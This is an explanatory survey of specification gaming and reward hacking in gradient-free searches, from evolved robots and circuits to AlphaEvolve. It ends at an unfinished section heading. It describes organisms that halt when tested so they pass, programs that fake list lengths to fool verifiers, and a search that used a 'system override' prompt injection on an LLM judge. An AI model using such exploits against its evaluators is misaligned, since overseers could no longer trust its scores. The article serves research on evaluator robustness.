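# Specification gaming in gradient-free search over model weights

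## How gradient-free search works and where its evaluator can fail

Gradient-free search, also called black-box search, is a family of methods for improving a machine-learning model by trying variants of it and comparing their scores. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the result. Gradient-free search uses only a single score for each variant. Engineers use it to mix several language models into one, choose training settings and design network structures. They have also used it to adjust every weight of language models with billions of weights.

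A gradient-free search improves whatever its score rewards, and scores are imperfect. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking when the score is a reward. They describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. The arm was trained with reinforcement learning, but a gradient-free search could have found the same trick. Such failures matter more when the score is meant to measure safety, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, because selecting on a faulty score can produce models that score better but are no safer.

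### The loop

A gradient-free search proposes candidates, scores each one, keeps or recombines the better ones, and starts again from the result. A candidate can be a set of weights, a list of training settings, a network design or a piece of code. The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score, including the test data, any simulator or judge, the scoring code and the rule that combines many results into one number. The score is called the candidate's fitness if the search uses it to decide which candidates to keep.

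*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares fitness to the criterion of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals in the hope of faster foals. For a legged robot, the criterion might be how far it walks before it falls. The researcher writes the criterion once, and the program then applies it thousands of times with nobody watching.

*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini et al., 2025), an open-source library for combining language models, runs a typical version of this loop. It starts with random merge recipes, which are lists of numbers that determine how to combine the source models. It builds each recipe's model and scores it on a set of questions. Then it picks parent recipes by fitness, crosses and perturbs their numbers to make new recipes, and repeats the process for a fixed number of generations. Afterward, it can rebuild the best models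 and test them on questions the search never used. Users can supply their own scoring code, such as a check that an answer is both correct and in the right language.

### What each search varies

The form of evolution strategies (ES) most relevant here varies all of a model's weights directly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) did this with language models of up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per round.

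Evolutionary merging varies far fewer numbers. Suppose several models all descend from one base model. Subtracting the base's weights from a descendant's gives a "task vector", the total change that further training made. A merged model is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the task vector of model $k$ and $\lambda_k$ says how much of it to add. The search varies the $\lambda_k$, sometimes along with settings that thin out the task vectors, and leaves the source models as they are. The best-known example, by Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, combined a Japanese model with two mathematics models. Their reported weight merge has just six searched numbers, two for each source model, and the search tried 1,000 settings of them. Finer recipes are possible. Akizuki, Kudo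 and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, gave each of the 32 layers in two source models its own coefficient, which makes 64 numbers. In a second design they left the weights alone and searched over which layers to stack, with 32 layer choices and 63 scaling factors. Scoring one merge took them about five minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. That cost tempts people to score on fewer questions, and so to accept a noisier score.

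The usual algorithm for merging is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution and, as *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) explains, reshapes that distribution after each round so that settings like the successful ones become more probable. This requires tracking how much each setting varies and how each pair varies together. That takes 21 values for six settings but would take more than $10^{19}$ for seven billion weights, so full CMA-ES is limited to merges with few settings.

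Hyperparameter search varies training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a data set and a list of settings and returns a trained model. The search picks the settings whose trained model has the lowest estimated error on validation data, which is held back from training. Architecture search chooses the network's structure in the same way. A search strategy proposes a structure, and in the simplest case, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the program trains a network with that structure, measures its performance on validation data and returns the estimate to the strategy.

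Hyperparameter search and architecture search therefore change the weights only indirectly, through training that normally uses gradients. Some architecture searches also use gradients in the outer loop, so they are not gradient-free. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a popular speed-up that replaces the discrete choice of structure with a continuous one so that the search can use gradients.

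### One update of an evolution strategy

Let $\theta$ be the current weights. An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies and adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to copy $i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random draws, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each copy gets a score $R_i$. The version that Qiu and colleagues use first compares each copy with its siblings by computing $Z_i = (R_i - m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of this round's scores. It then averages the noise of all the copies, each weighted by its $Z_i$, and steps in that direction:

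$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{Z_1\epsilon_1 + Z_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $Z_i$ is negative for a copy that scored below average. An earlier formula, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), weights the noise by the raw score and divides by $\sigma$. Qiu and colleagues fold the $1/\sigma$ into $\alpha$.

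Take an invented model with two weights, $\theta = (2, -1)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and four copies.

| Copy | Noise $\epsilon_i$ | Weights scored | Score $R_i$ | $Z_i$ | $Z_i\epsilon_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (2.10, −0.95) | 67 | 1.4 | (1.4, 0.7) |
| B | (−0.5, 1.0) | (1.95, −0.90) | 61 | 0.2 | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| C | (1.5, −1.0) | (2.15, −1.10) | 59 | −0.2 | (−0.3, 0.2) |
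| D | (−0.5, −1.5) | (1.95, −1.15) | 53 | −1.4 | (0.7, 2.1) |

The mean score is 60 and the standard deviation is 5. The last column averages to (0.425, 0.8). The step is one tenth of that, so the new weights are (2.0425, −0.92). Copy D scored worst of the four but contributes most to the change in the second weight, because the update moves the weights away from the noise in low-scoring copies as well as toward the noise in high-scoring ones.

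This calculation doesn't use the parent's own score. If the parent had scored 80, higher than every copy, the step would be the same. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) observed this situation in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, when they trained a seven-billion-weight language model on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per round. Partway through, the share of copies that beat the parent fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. Noise of that size hurts almost any copy, but the differences between damaged copies still carry information about which directions are good. Stepping toward the single best copy also worked, though less well than the weighted average. ES keeps none of its copies and uses all of them to choose a direction, so "try variants and keep the best" describes it only loosely.

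Much of each step is unrelated to the score. Dailey and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the score changes linearly with the weights. With $d$ weights and $N$ copies, the expected movement in the useful direction is $\alpha$, and the typical sideways movement is $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times larger. It does not harm the score in this model, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it changes behaviour that isn't scored.

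### What changes without a gradient

In ordinary supervised training, where the model learns from examples with known answers, the error must be a smooth enough function of the weights to differentiate. A program that searches an answer for the phrase "I can't help" and returns 1 or 0 has no useful gradient. A gradient-free search can still use it, because the evaluator can be any program, including one that reads files, calls another model, crashes on some inputs or stops after a time limit. Someone has to choose the score for a crash or timeout, or the code's default will apply.

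Reinforcement learning uses gradients, but it can also use any program as the evaluator. It trains a model by trying out actions and making the well-rewarded ones more probable. The gradient runs through the model's own action probabilities, so the reward can come from a black box. Salimans and colleagues contrast policy gradients, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that adds noise to the actions, with ES, which adds it to the weights. Both methods can exploit a bug in the reward code, and experiments are needed to determine which finds such bugs more often.

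Neither method uses information about why a score is high. Suppose a bug in the scoring code gives copy C in the table 99 points instead of 59. The mean rises to 70, C becomes the only copy above it, and the new weights are about (2.077, −1.020). The second weight moves down, whereas the correct scores would have moved it up. Salimans and colleagues replace scores with ranks before each update, which limits the damage from such outliers because C would count the same with 68 points as with 99. But C would still rank first, and if the bug keeps favouring the same kind of weights, the search will keep drifting toward them.

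### Noise, omission and defect

An evaluator can be wrong in three ways that need different remedies. For example, a team might merge a general assistant with a mathematics model and select merge recipes by a safety score, the percentage of harmful requests that the merged model refuses.

Noise is random error in the score. Suppose the team tries 500 recipes, each on its own random sample of 200 harmful requests, and every recipe has a true refusal rate of 90%. The top recipe will probably score around 96% by luck, and the team will report a gain that does not exist. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

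An omission is a wanted property that the score leaves out. The team's score accurately counts refusals of harmful requests but ignores refusals of harmless ones, so the search may settle on a recipe whose model refuses questions about kitchen knives and tax forms. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flipped block to an omission, since the designers had not required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face. Akiba and colleagues, who wanted a model that reasons in Japanese, prevented an omission by marking an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Without the language check, a merge that solved every problem in English would have received full marks.

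A defect is a bug or loophole that rewards the wrong thing. For example, the team's scoring program might treat a timed-out answer as a refusal because no harmful text came back. A recipe that damages the model so badly that it repeats one word until the time limit would then score 100%. Careless merges often produce broken models, so this example is plausible.

An omission is not always easy to distinguish from a defect. For instance, one could say that the team forgot to measure whether the model still produces language, which would make that failure an omission. Distinguishing noise from the other two matters more in practice, because more test requests reduce only noise. With an omission or a defect, they just make the wrong measurement more precise.

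### Gaming and overfitting

Overfitting to the evaluator is a score gain that disappears on fresh data or fresh random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws). The lucky recipe that scored 96% is an example, since it falls back to about 90% on new requests. The recipe that runs out the clock is specification gaming, and it will score 100% on new requests too, as long as the same code does the scoring. Testing on fresh data therefore exposes overfitting but can miss gaming entirely. To catch gaming, someone has to look at what the model does or score it with a procedure that doesn't share the flaw.

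Schneider and colleagues distinguish two problems that are often both called overfitting. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error. Overtuning is the harm that gap causes, measured as how much worse the current winner truly is than the best of the earlier winners. Suppose a search replaces a recipe whose true accuracy is 74% with one that scores 80% in validation. If the new recipe's true accuracy is 76%, its score was inflated but the search was right to choose it. If its true accuracy is 72%, the search has replaced the old recipe with a worse one. An inflated score is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient, because the search's choice depends on how the candidates rank. For a safety score, the inflation itself can matter, since somebody may read the score as a measure of how safe the model is.

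Some cases fall between gaming and overfitting. If a few test answers have leaked into a file that candidates can read, a candidate that copies them is exploiting a loophole, but its advantage disappears on new questions, as it would with overfitting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimization raises the measured reward while degrading the true objective. That definition excludes a trick that leaves real quality unchanged, while the definition of Krakovna and colleagues includes it. The wider definition is more useful here. Gaming and overfitting also belong in the same discussion, because selecting on a score produces both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has occurred.

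### Kinds of evidence

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the algorithm, but they add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. How often gradient-free searches find such exploits is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is uneven. Most of the famous examples are case reports. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Such reports prove that gaming can happen and often show exactly how, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned.

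Theory can predict how fast the gap between score and quality should grow with the number of candidates and the size of the evaluator's errors, but only under assumptions about those errors that a real evaluator may not meet. Controlled experiments can hold the evaluator fixed and change the search method, so they are the best evidence on whether gradient-free search games the evaluator more or less than gradient training does. So far they cover few tasks. In one, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, and reinforcement learning sometimes gamed the reward while evolution strategies (ES) did not. Records of how developers choose among model variants can show whether this kind of selection happens outside research papers, but they rarely describe the rejected variants. Tests of countermeasures can measure how much false gain a better evaluator removes, but only for the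 searches the testers ran.

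## Case reports of evolved programs, robots and circuits that gamed their evaluators

Most of the well-known case reports come from digital evolution, a field where researchers breed programs, simulated animals and circuits. Lehman and colleagues retell many of them, and older papers describe a few in more technical detail. Nearly all of these searches, like Mergenetic's, used some form of genetic algorithm, in which fitter parents leave more offspring and each offspring carries small random changes, called mutations.

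### Defects: deleted files and free energy

GenProg repairs faulty programs. It makes random edits to copies of a program, runs tests on each copy, and gives more offspring to the copies that pass more tests. In one series of experiments, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, but when the researchers inspected these programs, they found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all of these text files when it ran, and the comparison code gave a perfect score when it had no file to compare with.

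The deletion raised the score of the whole population, so the program that did it gained no advantage over its siblings. One random edit was enough to disable the evaluator, without selection favouring it, because the candidates ran on a machine where they could change the files that decided their scores. Every candidate then had the maximum score, so the search had no differences left to select on. Lehman and colleagues report that in this and other GenProg runs that went wrong, the researchers got working repairs after they rewrote the fitness function or banned certain program behaviours.

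Errors in simulated physics are another common kind of defect. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, varying both their bodies, which were made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that drove their joints. When he rewarded swimming speed, the search produced creatures that twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps with Euler's method, a simple approximation that was accurate enough for ordinary movement. With fast twitching, the errors added up and gave the creature energy it could not have gained under real physics. When he rewarded jumping, the search produced creatures that struck the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults, and later runs produced movement that obeyed the laws of physics.

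Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013 with simulated soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps were then large enough for their lowest cells to sink into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate quickly across the ground. The mistake was to let a robot's design set the accuracy of the simulator that scored it. Cheney's team added damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the rule for the time step.

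In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, rewarding programs that stopped the plane with low mechanical stress. He expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. This speed was the first sign of a problem. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. Some programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The evaluator treated this as zero stress and gave a perfect score to landings that would have destroyed the plane. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

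In the case closest to a search over model weights, a team at the University of Freiburg in 2018 used a simple evolution strategy to adjust the weights of neural networks that played Atari games from the raw screen image, with the game's points as the score. In the game Q\*bert, the search found two exploits. In one, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and earns points for killing the enemy. The game doesn't count the player's own fall as a lost life, so the player can repeat this until the time limit. In the other, the player finishes the first level in a particular sequence, after which the platforms blink, the next level never starts, and the score rises rapidly. This bug raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

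It's debatable whether the Q\*bert runs count as gaming. The benchmark's goal is the highest score, and the networks achieved it. But people compare Atari scores to judge how well a method can learn to play, and a million points from a stuck level is useless for that. Testing with new random seeds might not reveal the problem, since the bug is in the game itself.

### Omissions: falling over, and the order of the mushrooms

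Sims's attempt to evolve walking failed because of its scoring, although the physics was correct this time. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that scored well by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims had wanted movement that the creature could keep up, which the score didn't measure. He fixed this by giving each creature time to topple and settle before the measurement began.

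Peter Krcah, who later evolved jumping creatures on a different simulator, ran into the same problem twice. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. He therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some runs then showed a nearly tenfold improvement, but when Krcah watched the creatures, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, high into the air.

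Evolved networks can also exploit the order in which an evaluator presents its data. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the edible objects at random in each generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks. Some networks still scored well with almost no internal connections while ignoring most of their input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever its last reward suggested. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Testing on new objects alone would not have exposed it, because these networks would have scored just as well if food and poison still alternated.

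Lehman and colleagues tell several shorter stories of both kinds, some of them hard to file under either heading.

| What the search varied | What the evaluator rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to a faulty sorting program | Output in sorted order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Edits to a faulty program | Passing tests within a limit on processor use | Programs that slept forever, which used no processor time |
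| A network playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Wins against other students' programs | A move so far away that opponents ran out of memory while enlarging their boards, and crashed |
| Controllers for robots in a video game | Getting past walls | A wiggle that carried the robots straight up the walls |
| Lenses for an optical system | Meeting the formal specification as well as possible | A design twice as good as the supposed optimum, with one lens over 20 metres thick |
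| A map of underground rock layers | Agreement with the echoes of controlled explosions | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that an expert rejected on sight |

In the last two cases, the missing requirement was one that experts take for granted. For example, nobody specifies that a telescope lens must be thinner than a house, because no human designer would propose a thicker one.

### Avida: passing a test by behaving differently in it

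Avida, a research platform for digital evolution, has no written fitness function. Its candidates are short self-copying programs called digital organisms, and those that replicate fastest spread. Avida runs an organism faster if it performs certain computing tasks on its inputs, which lets it replicate faster.

Charles Ofria, a contributor to Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates without also evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. This should have stopped replication rates from improving, and at first it did, but then they began to rise again.

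Ofria eventually noticed that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved code that halted replication when it received those inputs, so the test measured no replication and they passed. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they performed their tasks and replicated quickly.

The test killed any mutant that replicated faster on all inputs. Mutants that were fast on ordinary inputs but happened to stop on the test inputs survived, and their descendants spread because they were fast. Improvements therefore accumulated only if the test couldn't detect them. This didn't require any organism to know that a test existed.

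Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones, so that organisms could not tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms evolved that performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking harmless in the test, and if it passed, it could use the task afterwards. Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms, but few of those that rarely did the task. An organism that did the task half the time would have had about a 13% chance of passing three tests, but one that did it a tenth of the time would have had a 73% chance. Ofria finally stopped relying on the isolated test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

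The Avida case is the closest early parallel to gaming a safety test. The parallel is strongest when a developer selects models for capability and uses a safety test to reject some of them, and the unsafe behaviour also helps capability. Avida had the same structure, because it selected strongly for speed outside the test and penalised speed inside it. A search that selects on the safety score alone doesn't reward candidates for being unsafe outside the test, though they may still behave differently there.

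### Circuits that used the room around them

Candidates in a simulation can exploit only what the programmer has put in, but candidates on physical hardware don't have that limit. In the best-known example, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a real reconfigurable chip. The chip had a grid of simple logic cells, of which Thompson used 100, with 1,800 bits specifying their behaviour and wiring. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components, although each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, far faster than the tones vary.

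To score a circuit, Thompson played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and accumulated the output voltage during each burst. With $i_t$ for the accumulated reading in burst $t$, fitness was proportional to

$$\left| \, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \; - \; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \, \right|,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are there because of an early failure. With both set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a small positive score, since the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Searches got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson then adjusted the constants until copying scored zero. They differ by less than 0.7%, so a measurement bias of that size had been enough to trap the search.

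The successful run used 50 candidates per generation for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To see how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. These unconnected cells probably acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

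This circuit was less fragile than later accounts suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, which the population had experienced during evolution, and developed slight faults when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in that region, and 100 more generations restored full performance. He proposed evolving sturdier circuits by scoring each candidate on about ten chips under different conditions, and later pursued the idea.

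The circuit also probably didn't game anything, since Thompson wanted evolution to use the physics of silicon freely, and it did. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a solution that exceeded expectations, a category they keep separate from exploits. The circuit's dependence on one patch of silicon is better described as mild overfitting to the evaluator.

The evolved radio is a clearer case of gaming. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The circuit had to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. In preliminary trials, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of real oscillation. Transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, so the search had nothing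 to build on. He therefore rewarded output amplitude even if the signal was noise, and gave a further reward for a stable frequency near the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, all within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Their output voltage rose when someone held a hand close to them. The evaluator sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, and the stray signal was stable enough over that time to get a good score. Layzell had anticipated interference from the 50 Hz hum of the mains, but not from the computers. His fitness function gave no frequency reward at or below 60 Hz, so that circuits could not benefit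 from picking up the hum.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as a rare example of a device that evolved a new sense, rather than as a fault to repair, and they report other circuits with equally odd dependencies. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground, which shows that measuring equipment can become part of the circuit being evaluated. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains, but once reloaded they worked again whether the iron was on or off.

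Thompson and Layzell both had to loosen their scoring to get a search started. Thompson's earlier evaluators checked only whether the output was above or below a logic gate's threshold, and those experiments failed. Partial credit let the search build on small improvements. In Layzell's case, credit for amplitude also rewarded a circuit that never oscillated. Tightening an evaluator may therefore close a loophole but leave the search unable to progress.

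### Counting the cases

*Specification gaming*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, put her public list of examples from many kinds of AI system at around 60 entries in April 2020. A copy with entries up to 2023, posted online under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, contains 69, of which 24 (about 35%) come from evolutionary searches. The 24 exclude two entries on Eurisko, a rule-discovery program from the early 1980s that the copy labels a genetic algorithm. An older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has entries up to 2021 and includes 25 evolutionary cases out of 62 (40%). The later copy has one fewer evolutionary case because it omits the mushroom experiment.

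None of the entries new to the later copy is evolutionary, and most concern language models, which had become the main object of interest. The falling share therefore doesn't mean that evolutionary searches had started gaming their evaluators less. In one new entry, a Bayesian optimizer, a gradient-free method that uses past scores to choose the next candidate, proposed unrealistic molecules that scored well on a calculated measure of quality. Counting only evolutionary entries thus slightly understates the gradient-free total.

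The list also overlaps heavily with Lehman and colleagues' collection. At least 17 of the 25 evolutionary entries in the older copy appear in both. Five of the other eight rest on a video, a blog post or a forum comment. Citing both collections as separate evidence largely counts the same cases twice.

### Anecdotes as evidence

These cases show that random changes and a score are enough to produce gaming, without a gradient or intent. In several of them, researchers traced the cause to a particular line of scoring code or a rule in the simulator.

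These case reports don't establish how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the number and variety of their stories suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but a hand-picked collection can't establish this, and they suggest surveying practitioners to measure it. Their "surprise" also covers more than gaming, since two of their four groups consist of legitimate solutions and parallels with biology. Bird and Layzell do report the number of runs in Layzell's experiment, which is unusual, but they don't say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs produced a radio.

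There is also a bias in the other direction, toward underreporting. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually describe the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one. A researcher who finds creatures falling over changes the fitness function, reruns the search and publishes only the second result. The published literature probably contains far fewer exploits than researchers have encountered, though nobody knows by how much.

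Undetected exploits are missing from the collection. The GenProg team saw a sudden crowd of perfect scores, Feldt's problem was solved too quickly, and Ofria's replication rates rose when they should have been flat. Krcah had to watch his creatures to find the exploit, and Layzell needed an oscilloscope. In each case, either the scores were odd or the candidate did something visibly absurd. An exploit that raised a score by a plausible 3% and left behaviour looking normal would be unlikely to reach a collection like this one. A suspicious result is also sometimes correct. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, tested every possible input, and found that the solution was right on all of them.

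Retellings have changed some of the details. They have made Thompson's circuit sound more fragile than it was, and Krakovna's list gives its intended goal as a connected digital circuit, although Thompson had deliberately dropped that restriction. Explanations of the Q\*bert cliff trick also differ. In Krakovna's list, each kill earns enough points for an extra life, while Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to the game's failure to count the fall. These discrepancies don't undermine the basic finding, but they matter to anyone using a case to learn how to build a better evaluator.

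Most of these systems were also tiny by current standards: ten transistors, 1,800 bits, a creature made of a few blocks. Their evaluators were usually a short formula or a home-made simulator, and researchers could often see what had gone wrong by watching a single candidate. The Q\*bert networks are closest to modern practice, because networks of that type often have millions of weights and the search adjusted those weights directly. They exploited a flaw that people had not found in decades of playing the commercial game, so an evaluator's age and heavy use are weak evidence that it has no loopholes.

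## Case reports from searches in which a language model writes the variants

In some recent evolutionary searches, a language model writes each new candidate, whereas older systems used random mutation. The candidates are computer programs rather than sets of weights, but these searches are still relevant to weight search because the selection step is the same.

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The system then repeatedly shows a language model some of the better programs found so far, asks for a modified version, and runs and scores the result. A random edit to a program usually breaks it or does nothing useful, whereas a language model makes an informed guess based on what it has learned about programming, including how test code can fail.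 Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They write that such a search can often get by with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than a search that makes small changes directly to a mathematical object.

If a search finds good solutions in fewer trials when a language model writes the variants than when they come from random mutation, it probably finds loopholes in fewer trials too, especially loopholes that need several coordinated lines of code. The case reports are consistent with this, but they can't show how large the effect is because nobody ran random mutation against the same evaluators.

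The number of programs also understates the optimization pressure on an evaluator, because each program is itself a search procedure in the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and may try millions. A program can therefore find a rounding error by brute force even if it was not written to look for one.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

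Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the problem's set-up instead of solving the problem. One common cause was a verifier that only approximated the real condition, for example by checking that a function was positive at sample points when it had to be positive everywhere.

Another cause was tolerance for small errors. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four such neighbours. Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, recalls in a blog post, copied online as *math discovery at scale*, that the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal, a test that a search can satisfy by bunching points together. The published scoring rule fixes the polygon's diameter at 1 and divides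 the error by the square of the shortest side, so bunching points makes the error larger. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three equidistant neighbours, but none with four. In another problem, about infinite cylinders that all touch each other, the search could have exploited numerical inaccuracies by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a box.

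For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that worked on a grid of any size, but the evaluator scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for every perfect square, but one of its programs gave inconsistent results on other sizes. The search selected programs by score alone, so the instruction to handle any size had no effect on selection.

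Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and started more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers call reward hacking a frequent failure. One participant described a program that defined its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. In Python, the language of these programs, a custom list can report any length its author chooses, so an evaluator that checks the length may get a false value. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluator, but this exploit didn't require that, because the evaluator relied on a list that the program had built.

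A language model acting as a critique agent checked each of the participants' planned experiments for known kinds of reward hack before the run began. Bäuerle and colleagues found that it caught common ones, but others still emerged during the runs. One participant said that often, when they thought a search was doing well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians dealt with this by starting with short runs, looking at pictures of the solutions, correcting the evaluator and restarting. The study supports the claim that hacks were common, but their rate can't be calculated because it doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments involved a hack or how many hacks the critique agent prevented.

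### Evaluators that contain a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evaluator used language models. Both are relevant to safety scores, which often depend on a language model's judgement.

In the first case, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program gained 1,000 units for a correct answer. It lost one unit each time it requested the function's value at a point, and ten each time it questioned an "oracle", a language model that had access to the function and was instructed never to reveal it completely. Testing one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of oracle calls, so the team could afford only a very cheap model. After a while, the evolved programs phrased their questions so that the oracle would sometimes state the function while explaining its answer. The best programs then differed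 mainly in how quickly they could get the oracle to do this.

The team fixed the leak by limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". The cheap model still often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

The other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards, each with a different rule about lying, stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. The evolved program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110, but it scored only $83 because the guards' model made mistakes on the convoluted questions that the strategy required.

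Clearer wording raised the score to $94. The language model that wrote the programs then proposed prompt injection, which means giving another model text designed to override its instructions. The final program announced a system override, ordered the guard to tell the truth, and scored the full $110. Because the evaluator had wrongly marked down a correct solution, attacking the evaluator earned a higher score. A safety judge that often misreads honest answers could create the same incentive.

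### Cache policies that kept everything

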